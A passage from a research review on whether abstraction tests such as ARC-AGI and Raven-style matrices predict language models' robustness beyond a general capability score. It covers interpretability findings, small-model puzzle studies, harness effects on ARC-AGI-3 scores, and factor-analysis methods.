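This example covers a single word, at the layers where the vectors worked best, but it illustrates the wider pattern. Function vectors usually had the larger effect when the format stayed the same. When the format changed, they often carried over features of the old format, such as the French language or the bracket before a multiple-choice answer. Concept vectors generally had smaller effects but were more consistent across formats. They had almost no effect unless the prompt already contained examples of the concept.

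Patching within one format is likely to find heads specific to that format, so Opiełka and colleagues also patched activity from one format into another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the most effective heads again included some of the function-vector heads but none of the top five concept-vector heads. The role of the concept heads in normal use is unclear. They may detect a concept that other heads then act on, or they may be a backup that the model seldom uses.

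These results may be compatible with the case for symbolic mechanisms, because the studies tested different kinds of abstraction. They seem to conflict because the symbolic induction heads are largely the same heads that produce function vectors; Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between the two measures. However, a head can represent "repeat the first item" for any tokens in a form that works for only one layout. A model with such heads could handle new symbols well but a new format badly. GPT-4 showed this pattern on digit matrices, where moving the blank hurt its performance far more than new symbols did, though nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the cause was the same.

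### "Same" and "next"

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, looked for a general representation of "next" and "previous" in Llama 3.1. It compared items in familiar lists, such as days of the week, with words and letters on either side of a marker. No head had a concept score above 0.16 for these two concepts, compared with a maximum of 0.75 for concepts such as "opposite". Llama 3.1 70B still got 98% of the items in familiar lists right, so it must have reached those answers in some other way.

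On letter strings in the ordinary alphabet, it got 35% right after one example. Accuracy fell to 10% with the mildest reordering of the alphabet and to zero with the two most severe. Each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so 35% is seven correct answers. The method also detects only representations that form a consistent direction, and the representation of "next" might take a more complicated form.

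Yang and colleagues did find that models use abstraction, induction and retrieval heads on letter strings that involve the next or previous letter. The findings are compatible if the model follows the same three steps for each kind of list but represents "next" differently in each. Yang and colleagues also found that the heads important for one task only partly overlapped with those important for another. For analogies between word meanings, the correlations with other tasks were low or even negative. A test of one relation may therefore reveal little about how a model handles another.

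Li and Webb's results suggest why "same" might become more abstract than "next". In ordinary text, almost any word can repeat, so a model cannot learn repetition by memorising which words repeat. But *b* follows *a* in nearly every alphabet a model sees, and Tuesday always follows Monday, so a memorised list works almost as well as a general idea of order, just as fixed roles worked in Li and Webb's training data. Nobody has tested this explanation on a full-sized language model.

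### Stored examples and bundles of heuristics

Medin and Schaffer's account of stored examples has a partial counterpart inside models. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) found it in three models with three to four billion parameters each. The models saw short sentences followed by made-up labels, such as *foo* after sentences about pleasant events and *bar* after sentences about unpleasant ones, and had to label a new sentence.

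1. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each example sentence (pleasant or unpleasant) into the position of its label.
2. When the model reaches the new sentence, it works out the class of that sentence.
3. About ninety heads in the upper layers compare this class with the classes stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.

The lookup resembles retrieval from a memory of examples, but the model compares those examples differently than Medin and Schaffer's theory predicts. In their theory, a near-copy of the new item has much more influence than a vaguely similar one. In Gao and Gao's experiments, the details of an example hardly mattered. Replacing one of six example sentences with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the odds of the original answer by a factor of about 18, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class changed the odds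 by less than a tenth. The model they tested therefore stores examples one by one but compares them by category. A prototype theory would explain that comparison better.

There is also evidence that models generalize from examples in their training data, not only from those in the prompt. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues studied how GPT-J, an open model, turns invented adjectives into nouns by adding *-ity* or *-ness*. They fitted two models to GPT-J's training data, one based on rules and the other on similarity to stored words. Both predicted GPT-J's choices equally well where English is regular, but the similarity model did much better where English varies. GPT-J was also sensitive to how often it had seen individual words, even among regular forms, which a rule would not explain.

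In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues traced how several open models add, subtract, multiply and divide, and found that they rely on heuristics. The models use many neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, rather than a single general procedure or plain memorisation. For 47 + 38, one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 90 and another might favour answers ending in 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they point to 85. A set of heuristics like this can be accurate over the familiar range of numbers without containing a rule that would extend beyond it. None of the theories of concepts describes this well, though, as in family resemblance, many partial cues can take the place of a definition.

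These findings are compatible with the evidence for symbolic mechanisms because the two come from different tasks. Repeating random tokens leaves a model little to memorise, while English suffixes have many exceptions to any simple rule. A model may well use variables for the first task and stored examples for the second. If so, predicting its behaviour under a particular shift requires knowing which mechanism it uses for that kind of input, and we can't learn that from a score on one type of puzzle.

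### From toy tasks to models in use

The symbolic mechanism is too common among capable models to explain why some of them handle change better than others. Yang and colleagues examined 13 models. The four versions of GPT-2, from 2019, did poorly on the ABA and ABB problems and showed no clear evidence of abstraction heads. The other nine solved the problems almost perfectly after ten examples and had all three types of head. To forecast behaviour, researchers would need to measure how strongly or widely each model relies on these heads and compare that with its accuracy on altered inputs outside the task, which none of these studies does.

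Their tasks also require only one short answer, which the model gives without written reasoning. A current model may write thousands of tokens while solving a grid puzzle, and can test a rule against the examples or run code as it does so. The heads that complete *hat pen ?* probably contribute to each step, but nobody has shown how they affect the choice of rule over a long solution. Written reasoning could also make up for the lack of a general "next" when the alphabet is unfamiliar.

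Li and Webb trained their networks only on these short sequences, and the networks reproduced only part of what happens in a large model. They developed abstraction heads, but they applied the rule by gradually transforming the representation of the last two tokens, without separate induction and retrieval heads. Li and Webb suspect that producing the rest would require a wider range of rules. Their experiments are good evidence that varied data can cause abstraction, but they can't establish how varied a commercial model's training data was for any given rule. Outsiders usually can't see such a model's internal activity either, so they can't run these tests on it and can judge it only by its answers.

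## Does skill on one set of puzzles carry over to new puzzles?

A puzzle score should predict success on other puzzles more easily than anything else. If a model solves one set of grids but fails on another built from the same ideas, there is little reason to expect it to handle a change outside puzzles, such as a new tax law. The best-controlled evidence comes from small models, because researchers chose how to train them. The ARC-AGI series provides a less controlled test of commercial models, since each new version contained puzzles unlike those in the last.

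### Small models trained on known puzzles

*A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) trained three small models on grid puzzles in over 1,000 training and test runs. The puzzles came from ARC-TGI, a collection of 461 short programs that each generate endless variations of one puzzle. For example, one program scatters coloured bars across a grid, and the solver always has to join them into a stack, but the number, length and colour of the bars vary.

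Qwen3 has 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), and T5Gemma has about 2 billion. Qwen1.5-MoE has 14.3 billion but uses only 2.7 billion at a time. The table shows the share of grids each model got exactly right.

| Training and test puzzles | Qwen3 | Qwen1.5-MoE | T5Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| New grids from programs used in training | 54.4% | 32.8% | 21.1% |
| Original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 3.5% | 2.75% | 2.0% |
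| Trained on small grids, tested on small | 68.5% | 53.1% | 64.4% |
| Trained on small grids, tested on large | 24.3% | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Trained on large grids, tested on large | 65.0% | 42.4% | 33.9% |
| Trained on large grids, tested on small | 51.4% | 36.4% | 45.0% |

The original set has 400 puzzles, so the models solved 14, 11 and 8 of them. Nishat and colleagues tested each model at several stages of training and reported its best result, so even these figures overstate how well the models typically did. Qwen3's score on the original puzzles varied between 0.25% and 3.5% during training and did not rise steadily as the model got better at the familiar ones.

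The original puzzles are harder as well as new, and Nishat and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of difficulty and novelty. Testing on programs held back from training would help. ARC-TGI allows such a test, but they did not report one.

Grid size gives a cleaner comparison because the rules stay the same. Small grids were at most 15 by 15, and large ones were bigger than 16 by 16. Qwen3 lost 44 points when it was trained on small grids and tested on large ones, but only 14 in the reverse direction. T5Gemma, when trained on large grids, scored 11 points higher on small grids than on large ones. This may be partly because a large grid is a much longer text, and a model trained only on small grids never has to track a cell across that distance. T5Gemma can also read less text at once than Qwen3, though the results don't show how much that contributed.

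Scores on small grids also failed to predict which model would do better on large ones. T5Gemma beat Qwen1.5-MoE by 11 points on small grids, but got less than half as many right as Qwen1.5-MoE on large ones.

An average score can also hide how few rules a model has learned. Of 191 programs, Qwen3 did well on only about 50, Qwen1.5-MoE on 25 and T5Gemma on 10, while many others stayed near zero. Increasing the number of training programs from 60 to 193 raised Qwen3's accuracy on the same 50 programs from 39.3% to 51.6%. This fits Li and Webb's finding that varied data encourage abstraction, but all 50 programs were part of the training, so the gain doesn't measure performance on new rules.

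Scores also depended on the answer format. When the models had to write a program for the rule instead of drawing the output grid, Qwen1.5-MoE rose from 33.7% to 59.0% and overtook Qwen3, which rose from 44.3% to 52.3%.

Nishat and colleagues warn that these results do not establish that the models lack abstract reasoning, because a wrong grid does not show how the model produced it. They used one model of each type and did not repeat runs to measure the effect of chance. Results from models this small are also poor predictors of how well a commercial model would do. The study does show that a model can get half the grids right on familiar rules and almost none on unfamiliar puzzles in the same format.

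### Tuning only the input

A model may fail on a new puzzle because it cannot reason about it or because it cannot read it properly. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2025), in *What is an "Abstract Reasoner"?*, tried to distinguish these two causes using Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023. On a text version of the RAVEN matrices, the model got 12.9% right, about the same as guessing.

Yun and colleagues then tuned only the model's embedding layer, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, and left the layers that process those numbers unchanged. Accuracy became nearly perfect on RAVEN and on ACRE, in which the solver works out which objects switch on a light, but stayed low on ARC puzzles. They compare an untuned model to a program written for one kind of database. In their view, the program's failure to read another kind doesn't show that it is incapable of logic.

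Tuning a model on one kind of puzzle helped it with another, but mostly by making it familiar with the words and numbers that describe the shapes. After tuning on matrices with a single shape in each cell, the model needed only 80 examples of more crowded matrices to do about as well as a model without that first round of tuning did with all 8,000. When Yun and colleagues shuffled the answers in the first round, so that there was no rule to learn, the model benefited almost as much.

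Yun and colleagues used the original version of RAVEN to match earlier work, so the near-perfect score may come partly from the shortcut in that test's answer options. They point out that tuning the embedding layer may also teach the model part of the task.

This distinction matters for judging what a model is capable of, but it is less useful for predicting its behavior. A company that uses a model without tuning it gets the untuned accuracy, whatever causes the failures.

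### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The table follows leading models through the series. For version 3, it gives scores in the standard test setup.

| Version | First results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (November 2019) | GPT-3, 2020: 0% | GPT-4o, 2024: 5%<br>o3, December 2024: 75.7%<br>GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 98.5% |
| 2 (March 2025) | o3, spring 2025: 3.0% | GPT-5.2 Pro, late 2025: 54.2%<br>Gemini 3 Deep Think, by February 2026: 84.6%<br>GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026: 95.8% |
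| 3 (March 2026) | Best model at launch: 0.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol, early July 2026: 7.8%<br>Claude Opus 5, late July: 30.2%<br>GPT-6 Astra, September: 62.7%<br>Claude Fable 5.2, November: 79% |

Version 1 went unsolved for five years. When OpenAI's o3 succeeded, François Chollet said it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). o3 scored 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. Chollet also noted that OpenAI had trained it on the public version 1 puzzles.

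The harder version 2 came out three months later. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* compares o3's score with a human average of 60%. The o3 that OpenAI released differed somewhat from the system tested in December, but that difference could hardly explain so large a drop.

Scores dropped again with version 3. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 68.8% of version 2 in early 2026, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026). A month later, no leading model reached 1% on version 3. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3.

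### What the adapted setup changed

Version 3 scores also depend heavily on the harness, the software that shows the model each frame of a game and passes back its moves. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. It discards the model's reasoning after each move and keeps only whatever notes the model wrote.

The adapted harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier conversation when it gets too long. It changes neither the games nor the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both sets of scores:

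| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the adapted harness, which kept its memory intact, Astra succeeded at every level of effort, so its main difficulty in the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had already worked out. It also used about half as many tokens in the adapted harness on games it solved in both, which suggests that it no longer had to repeat its reasoning.

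On 96% of levels, Astra at maximum effort in the adapted harness used fewer moves than the typical person who finished the level, so it did not succeed by trying every possible move.

Which score is fairer depends on the comparison. The people who set the human standard could remember their own thoughts, so the adapted harness is closer to their situation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI also argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it. ARC Prize replied that a standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and it now publishes both scores. For a forecast, the better score is the one from the setup closest to how people will use the model, and many products keep a model's earlier reasoning.

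By November 2026, the choice of harness affected which model came first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, apparently both with the adapted harness. For the standard harness, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz gives 79% for Fable and, quoting ARC Prize, 70.3% for Astra.

### Narrow skill or general ability?

Vahdati and colleagues take the drops in scores between versions as evidence of narrow skill. Scores fell by a factor of two to three from version 1 to version 2, whether a system searched for programs, used a neural network or combined the two. They conclude that all three approaches have a basic limitation in combining rules.

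However, part of the fall comes from harder puzzles. The survey puts human performance at 100% on every version, but according to *ARC Prize 2025*, the version 2 figure means that at least two people solved each puzzle. Individuals average about 77% on version 1's public evaluation puzzles and 60% on version 2, so people's scores also fall, though by less than those of the systems in the survey.

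GPT-6.2 Astra has since largely overcome this limitation, scoring 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2. Weaker models still do much worse on version 2. For example, Reflection's Beam 1.0 falls from 74.0% to 23.5%.

People who see general ability in these results can point to how quickly scores recovered. Leading models took five years to pass 75% on version 1 and less than one year to do so on version 2. On version 3, their scores rose from under 1% to 62.7% in just over five months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. Opus 5 also solved five games that no model had solved before.

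But these recoveries came from new models. The o3 model that scored 3% on version 2 did not improve. OpenAI replaced it with models that scored higher. Fast recovery is good evidence of how quickly companies improve their models, but weaker evidence of how well any one model adapts to an unfamiliar task. A model installed today and given a new kind of task next month is in the same position as a model tested on the day a new benchmark launches.

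Companies can also target the test specifically. A Hacker News commenter quotes Chollet as predicting that version 3 would last about a year, depending on "how much it gets explicitly targeted". Models beat it in half that time. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in scores came from training on similar games.

Results from models that nobody retrained are more informative. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, went further with a harness that makes the model proceed much as a physicist would:

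1. Decide which parts of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter.
2. Write a program that predicts what each move will do.
3. Compare its predictions with what has happened so far, and correct it.
4. Plan the next moves using the program.

With this harness, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games. Opus 4.8 played first, and Fable 5 replayed any game where Opus 4.8 scored below 80. The models were unchanged, so by July 2026 they already had most of the skill these games require, and their scores in the standard harness understated that skill.

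That is the best evidence for the general reading, but the models had help. People devised the four steps and could study the public games while doing so. A model in ordinary use might not work this way without being told to. By September, Astra did some of it unprompted, writing compact notes on how objects in a game interacted. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models who ran the infant experiments with ABA patterns, welcomed this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he said that the key question was how robust the ability is, and that the answer was still unknown.

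Neither interpretation fits all the evidence. Narrow skill alone cannot explain why the same models mastered the games once they had better software around them. But if the models had a general ability they could readily apply to anything new, they should not have needed the software.

### Predicting version 3 from version 2

Models ranked in largely the same order on version 2 and version 3. ARC Prize lists scores on both versions for 19 models from July to November 2026, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.89. Version 2 therefore separated strong models from weak ones well, but almost any hard benchmark might do the same.

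It did much worse at telling strong models apart. Six of the 19 scored between 80% and 93% on version 2:

| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

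Among these six, the correlation between scores on versions 2 and 3 is only 0.2. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small tied on version 1 and were two points apart on version 2, but they were 70 points apart on version 3.

The harness may explain much of this. The list gives one version 3 score per model without naming the harness used, and the adapted harness raised Astra's score by 80 points at low effort. Six models is also a very small sample. Still, GPT-5.6 had the highest version 2 score of the six but came fifth on version 3.

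### Very small solvers

A model can score well on grid puzzles without being able to do much else. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, far fewer than even the small models in Nishat and colleagues' study. It guesses the output grid, then runs the same small network repeatedly to improve the guess. Vahdati and colleagues report that it reached 45% on version 1.

CompressARC has only 76,000 parameters and no training before it receives a puzzle. It searches for the shortest description of all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one, on the principle that the answer giving the shortest description is probably right. It solved between 20% and 34% of version 1 puzzles.

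In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on a single graphics card. The network trains on the demonstrations from the same puzzles it has to solve, with the answers hidden, and learns a separate set of numbers for each puzzle. On ARC-AGI-1, it matched the Tiny Recursive Model and the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, in which a slow network and a fast one take turns. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

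None of these networks can read a sentence. GPT-4o, which could translate, summarise and write code, scored 5% on version 1. Vakde used the public puzzles and GPT-4o's score may come from hidden ones, but that could hardly explain a 39-point gap. The scores would therefore be a poor guide to choosing a system for answering customers' emails, because the higher-scoring one cannot read them.

In the test's defense, the small solvers do what Chollet wanted. They work out new rules from a few examples, with little built-in knowledge and little experience, so they should do well by his definition of intelligence on grid puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues see them in much the same way. But this means that even a solver that learns new rules efficiently may do so only in the format it was built for.

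Specialised systems have since done well on the harder versions too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% on hidden version 2 puzzles in the 2026 ARC Prize contest, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. The team Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes contest entries as purpose-built for the prize, but some build on general models. Tufa Labs' entry in June, for example, was a small language model that played the games by writing and running Python code.

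Commercial models do not necessarily get their scores in the same way as these systems. GPT-6.2 Astra clearly has wide abilities, whatever its score on grid puzzles. But a company can train a specialised skill into a general model, which would raise its puzzle score without changing how it handles a misspelt email.

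## Do abstraction scores say more than a general capability score?

Models that do well on grid puzzles usually do well on mathematics, coding and exam questions too. If they also handle misspelt emails better, that may be mostly because a stronger model tends to be better at nearly everything. Similarly, schoolchildren with bigger feet read better because they are older and have had more lessons, so shoe size doesn't help predict reading ability among children of the same age.

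When each model already has a general capability score, an abstraction score is useful only if it helps predict which of several similarly capable models will be more robust, meaning that their performance holds up better under distribution shift.

### How to extract a general factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The simplest method, principal component analysis, then takes four steps:

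1. Rescale each column so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.
2. Calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
3. Find the set of weights that makes the weighted sum of a model's rescaled scores vary as much as possible from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1.
4. Use that sum as the model's general score.

For K benchmarks with rescaled scores z and weights w, the general score is

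G = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_K z_K

G accounts for λ/K of all variation, where λ is the variance of G. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r, then λ = 1 + (K − 1)r. Three benchmarks that all correlate at 0.8 give λ = 2.6 and a share of 87%. Three unrelated benchmarks would still give 33%. A high share therefore means only that the benchmarks correlate strongly, whatever the reason.

Factor analysis, a related method, treats each score as a loading times the general factor, plus a part specific to that benchmark. The loading is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied this method to 591 models and 12 tests. The squared loadings added up to 7.87 out of a possible 12, so the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. The average correlation between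 tests was 0.73. In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a factor that accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. Part of that 90% reflects improvement over time, since later models beat earlier ones on every benchmark. When Krakauer subtracted the steady rise in each benchmark's scores over the years, the share fell to 77%.

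Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models have specialised. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among models from late 2024 onwards. But the later group contains only four models, too few to establish a decline.

His other evidence is that most correlations between the five benchmarks turned negative after he removed the general factor, with an average of −0.24. But the method itself produces an average close to that, because removing one component from K equally weighted benchmarks makes the average remaining correlation −1/(K − 1), or −0.25 for five. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of separate skills. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate-level science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53.

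Neither Krakauer's five benchmarks nor Ilić and Gignac's 12 include an abstraction test. Ilić and Gignac labelled three of their tests "fluid reasoning", the psychologists' term for solving unfamiliar problems, but one involves identifying the most likely continuation of an everyday scene and the other two are arithmetic. The everyday-scene test correlated at 0.95 with a reading test but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with the two arithmetic tests. Ilić and Gignac did not find the four separate abilities they expected, but this is little evidence about grid puzzles.

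The choice of tests also affects how many factors appear. An earlier study by Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test collections that are too narrow, because the method needs tests of most of the relevant abilities.

### Is the factor just model size?

In Ilić and Gignac's data, models' scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters. Kearns argues that the factor is largely a stand-in for size. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One factor accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and model size explained about 47% of the variation in models' scores on that factor.

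Kearns proposes an alternative, the structured capabilities model, which includes size explicitly:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + a remainder specific to the model

adjusted task score = loadings × capabilities + an error specific to the task

The adjustment allows for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as models grow, rising from chance towards 100%. Kearns estimated five capabilities for each model. The three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation, so none dominated. He concludes that the single general factor was an illusion produced by leaving out model size.

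Kearns's own comparisons only partly support that conclusion. When he kept the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors came to 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. The dominant factor therefore seems to have broken up more because of the curve than because he included size. When he removed the effect of size from each task separately, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so a model that beats others of its size on one task still tends to beat them on the rest.

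He then tested how well the model predicts a task it has not seen, and compared it with observational scaling laws. Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's performance from its size or from the computation used to train it. Observational scaling laws, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024, work from its results on other benchmarks. They take a few principal components of those results as a list of capabilities, s, and predict a new score as

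score ≈ σ(β · s + α)

where σ is an S-shaped function and β and α come from fitting the formula to data. Principal components leave no room for errors specific to one benchmark, such as a confusing answer format, so these errors can leak into the capability estimates. Kearns's model gives them a separate term.

Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. He fitted the relationship between those capabilities and scores on the held-out task using the 80% of models that did worst on it, then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

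| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error on top models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model had lower error than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.637). About 70% of the gap between their average errors comes from a single task.

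The bottom row shows that size alone predicted the hidden tasks far worse than results on other tasks did. Comparing models of equal size would therefore be a weak way to compare equally capable ones, also because one model can get very different scores at two levels of reasoning effort. It would be impossible for most commercial models, because their makers don't publish parameter counts.

### Where puzzle scores sit

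In people, about half the variation in Raven scores reflects general ability, on Gignac's estimate. The evidence on models is thinner.

Benchmarks of all kinds tend to rank models similarly. In *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the median rank correlation between two benchmarks is 0.73. It is 0.79 within a category such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between categories. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures, because almost any test will rank a 2025 model above a 2019 one. A narrow range lowers them. For example, scores on ARC-AGI versions 2 and 3 correlated closely across all 19 models but hardly at all among the six strong ones.

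Epoch AI also publishes a single capability index, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. Individual benchmarks' correlations with the index range from 0.46 to 0.96. Epoch AI calculates the index from 59 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so a correlation between either puzzle set and the index is partly a correlation of a score with itself. A fair comparison would recalculate the index without them.

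A gap between average scores on two tests doesn't show whether the scores are correlated. If three models scored 90, 92 and 94 on an exam and 5, 10 and 15 on abstraction puzzles, the correlation would be perfect. Several researchers claim that abstraction is a separate dimension, and Vahdati and colleagues base this claim on such a gap. They call knowledge and fluid reasoning "orthogonal challenges" because models scored above 90% on many categories of MMLU, a broad exam, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. That gap has since closed, and the best models now score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2.

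Haznitrama and colleagues tested this more directly by giving ten models Raven-style matrices as images and comparing the scores with other benchmarks. Raven scores correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 but at only 0.09 with an average of 11 general benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the two puzzle tests share an abstract visual reasoning factor that standard benchmarks often don't measure.

If that is right, a puzzle score provides information that a general score lacks. But only six models had ARC-AGI-2 scores, so the 95% interval for the 0.87 is roughly 0.20 to 0.99. Even with all ten models, the interval for the 0.09 would run from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the link with general capability could still be fairly strong. The image matrices were also the best of several predictors of ARC-AGI-2, and picking the best of several tends to exaggerate a correlation.

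Two details of the experiment could have hidden a link with general capability. Haznitrama and colleagues switched off reasoning for two of the models on the Raven test because they used up their output limits. A model that reads images badly can also get a low Raven score even if it reasons well about text.

The blog post *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* grouped 27 benchmarks by how similarly the same models scored on them. Both ARC-AGI sets fell into a group with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions. Epoch AI's general index fell into a different group, along with competition mathematics and graduate-level science. This is weak support for a separate dimension, because the post's author describes the ARC-AGI group as leftovers and suspects that its members are alike mainly in being modern and too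 hard for old models. Many pairs of benchmarks also had few models in common.

*A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, claims most strongly that abstraction is separate from general capability. It gives each model four ability scores instead of one, and the four predicted held-out scores much better than a single score did. The benchmarks that best define one of the four abilities, which the paper calls Fluid Intelligence, are ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-1 and VPCT, a test of predicting which bucket a falling ball will land in. The other three abilities are scientific knowledge, work on long tasks, and older question-answering tests.

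However, only 6% of the table is filled in, with about six scores per test-taker. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The results became consistent only after the Lab assumed that experts are at least as good as average people at everything and that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last.

A bigger problem is that the test-takers include people as well as models. Most people find ARC-AGI puzzles easy and do badly on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both, so the Lab added more abilities. The Fluid Intelligence score may therefore describe how people differ from models better than how models differ from each other, but forecasts about models depend on the differences between models. Fitting the four abilities to models alone would be a better test.

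### One ability or many trained together

Whether puzzle skill can separate from general capability depends on why benchmark scores correlate. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but scores still rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers work on them all.

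The table of scores would look much the same in both worlds, but the forecasts would differ. In the deep world, a higher puzzle score suggests that a model will handle misspelt emails better, however the developer achieved it, while in the contingent world it suggests this only if the developer also worked on messy text.

Epoch AI finds slight evidence for the contingent world. In its data, the first principal component captures about half the variation, and the second is barely distinguishable from noise. Models that score high on the second component are good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, and the top five are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that a company can push one group of skills ahead of the others. It suggests testing the two possibilities with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for, though outsiders can't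 be sure what a model saw in training.

### Holding capability constant

Even if abstraction is a separate dimension, the separate part may have nothing to do with robustness. It might consist of skill at reading grids, for example. A partial correlation addresses this by estimating how strongly two measures go together once a third has been taken into account. For abstraction (A), robustness (R) and general capability (C), the formula is

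r(A,R given C) = [r(A,R) − r(A,C) × r(R,C)] / √[(1 − r(A,C)²) × (1 − r(R,C)²)]

The product in the numerator is the correlation that abstraction and robustness would have if capability were the only link between them. The denominator rescales the remainder because capability already explains much of the variation in both.

None of the studies above reports all three correlations, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose abstraction correlates with robustness at 0.60 and with capability at 0.85, and robustness correlates with capability at 0.65.

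1. Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.85 × 0.65 = 0.5525.
2. The observed 0.60 exceeds that by 0.0475.
3. The denominator is √(0.2775 × 0.5775), or about 0.40.
4. The partial correlation is 0.0475 / 0.40, or about 0.12.

The correlation drops from 0.60 to a partial correlation of 0.12. With 20 models, the 95% interval for the original correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.82, so researchers could be fairly confident of some link. The interval for the partial correlation runs from about −0.35 to 0.54, so researchers can't tell from 20 models whether the puzzles add a lot to the forecast, add nothing or even have a slight negative correlation with the outcome. To distinguish 0.12 from zero, they would need about 275 independent models. Epoch AI reports its index for only 264, many of which are closely related.

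A modest positive result could also arise solely because the capability score is imprecise. Suppose, in another invented example, that abstraction and robustness each correlate at 0.8 with true capability and have no other connection. They will then correlate with each other at 0.64. If the available capability score correlates at only 0.9 with true capability, it will correlate with each of them at 0.72. The formula then gives (0.64 − 0.5184) / (1 − 0.5184), or about 0.25, although the true value is zero.

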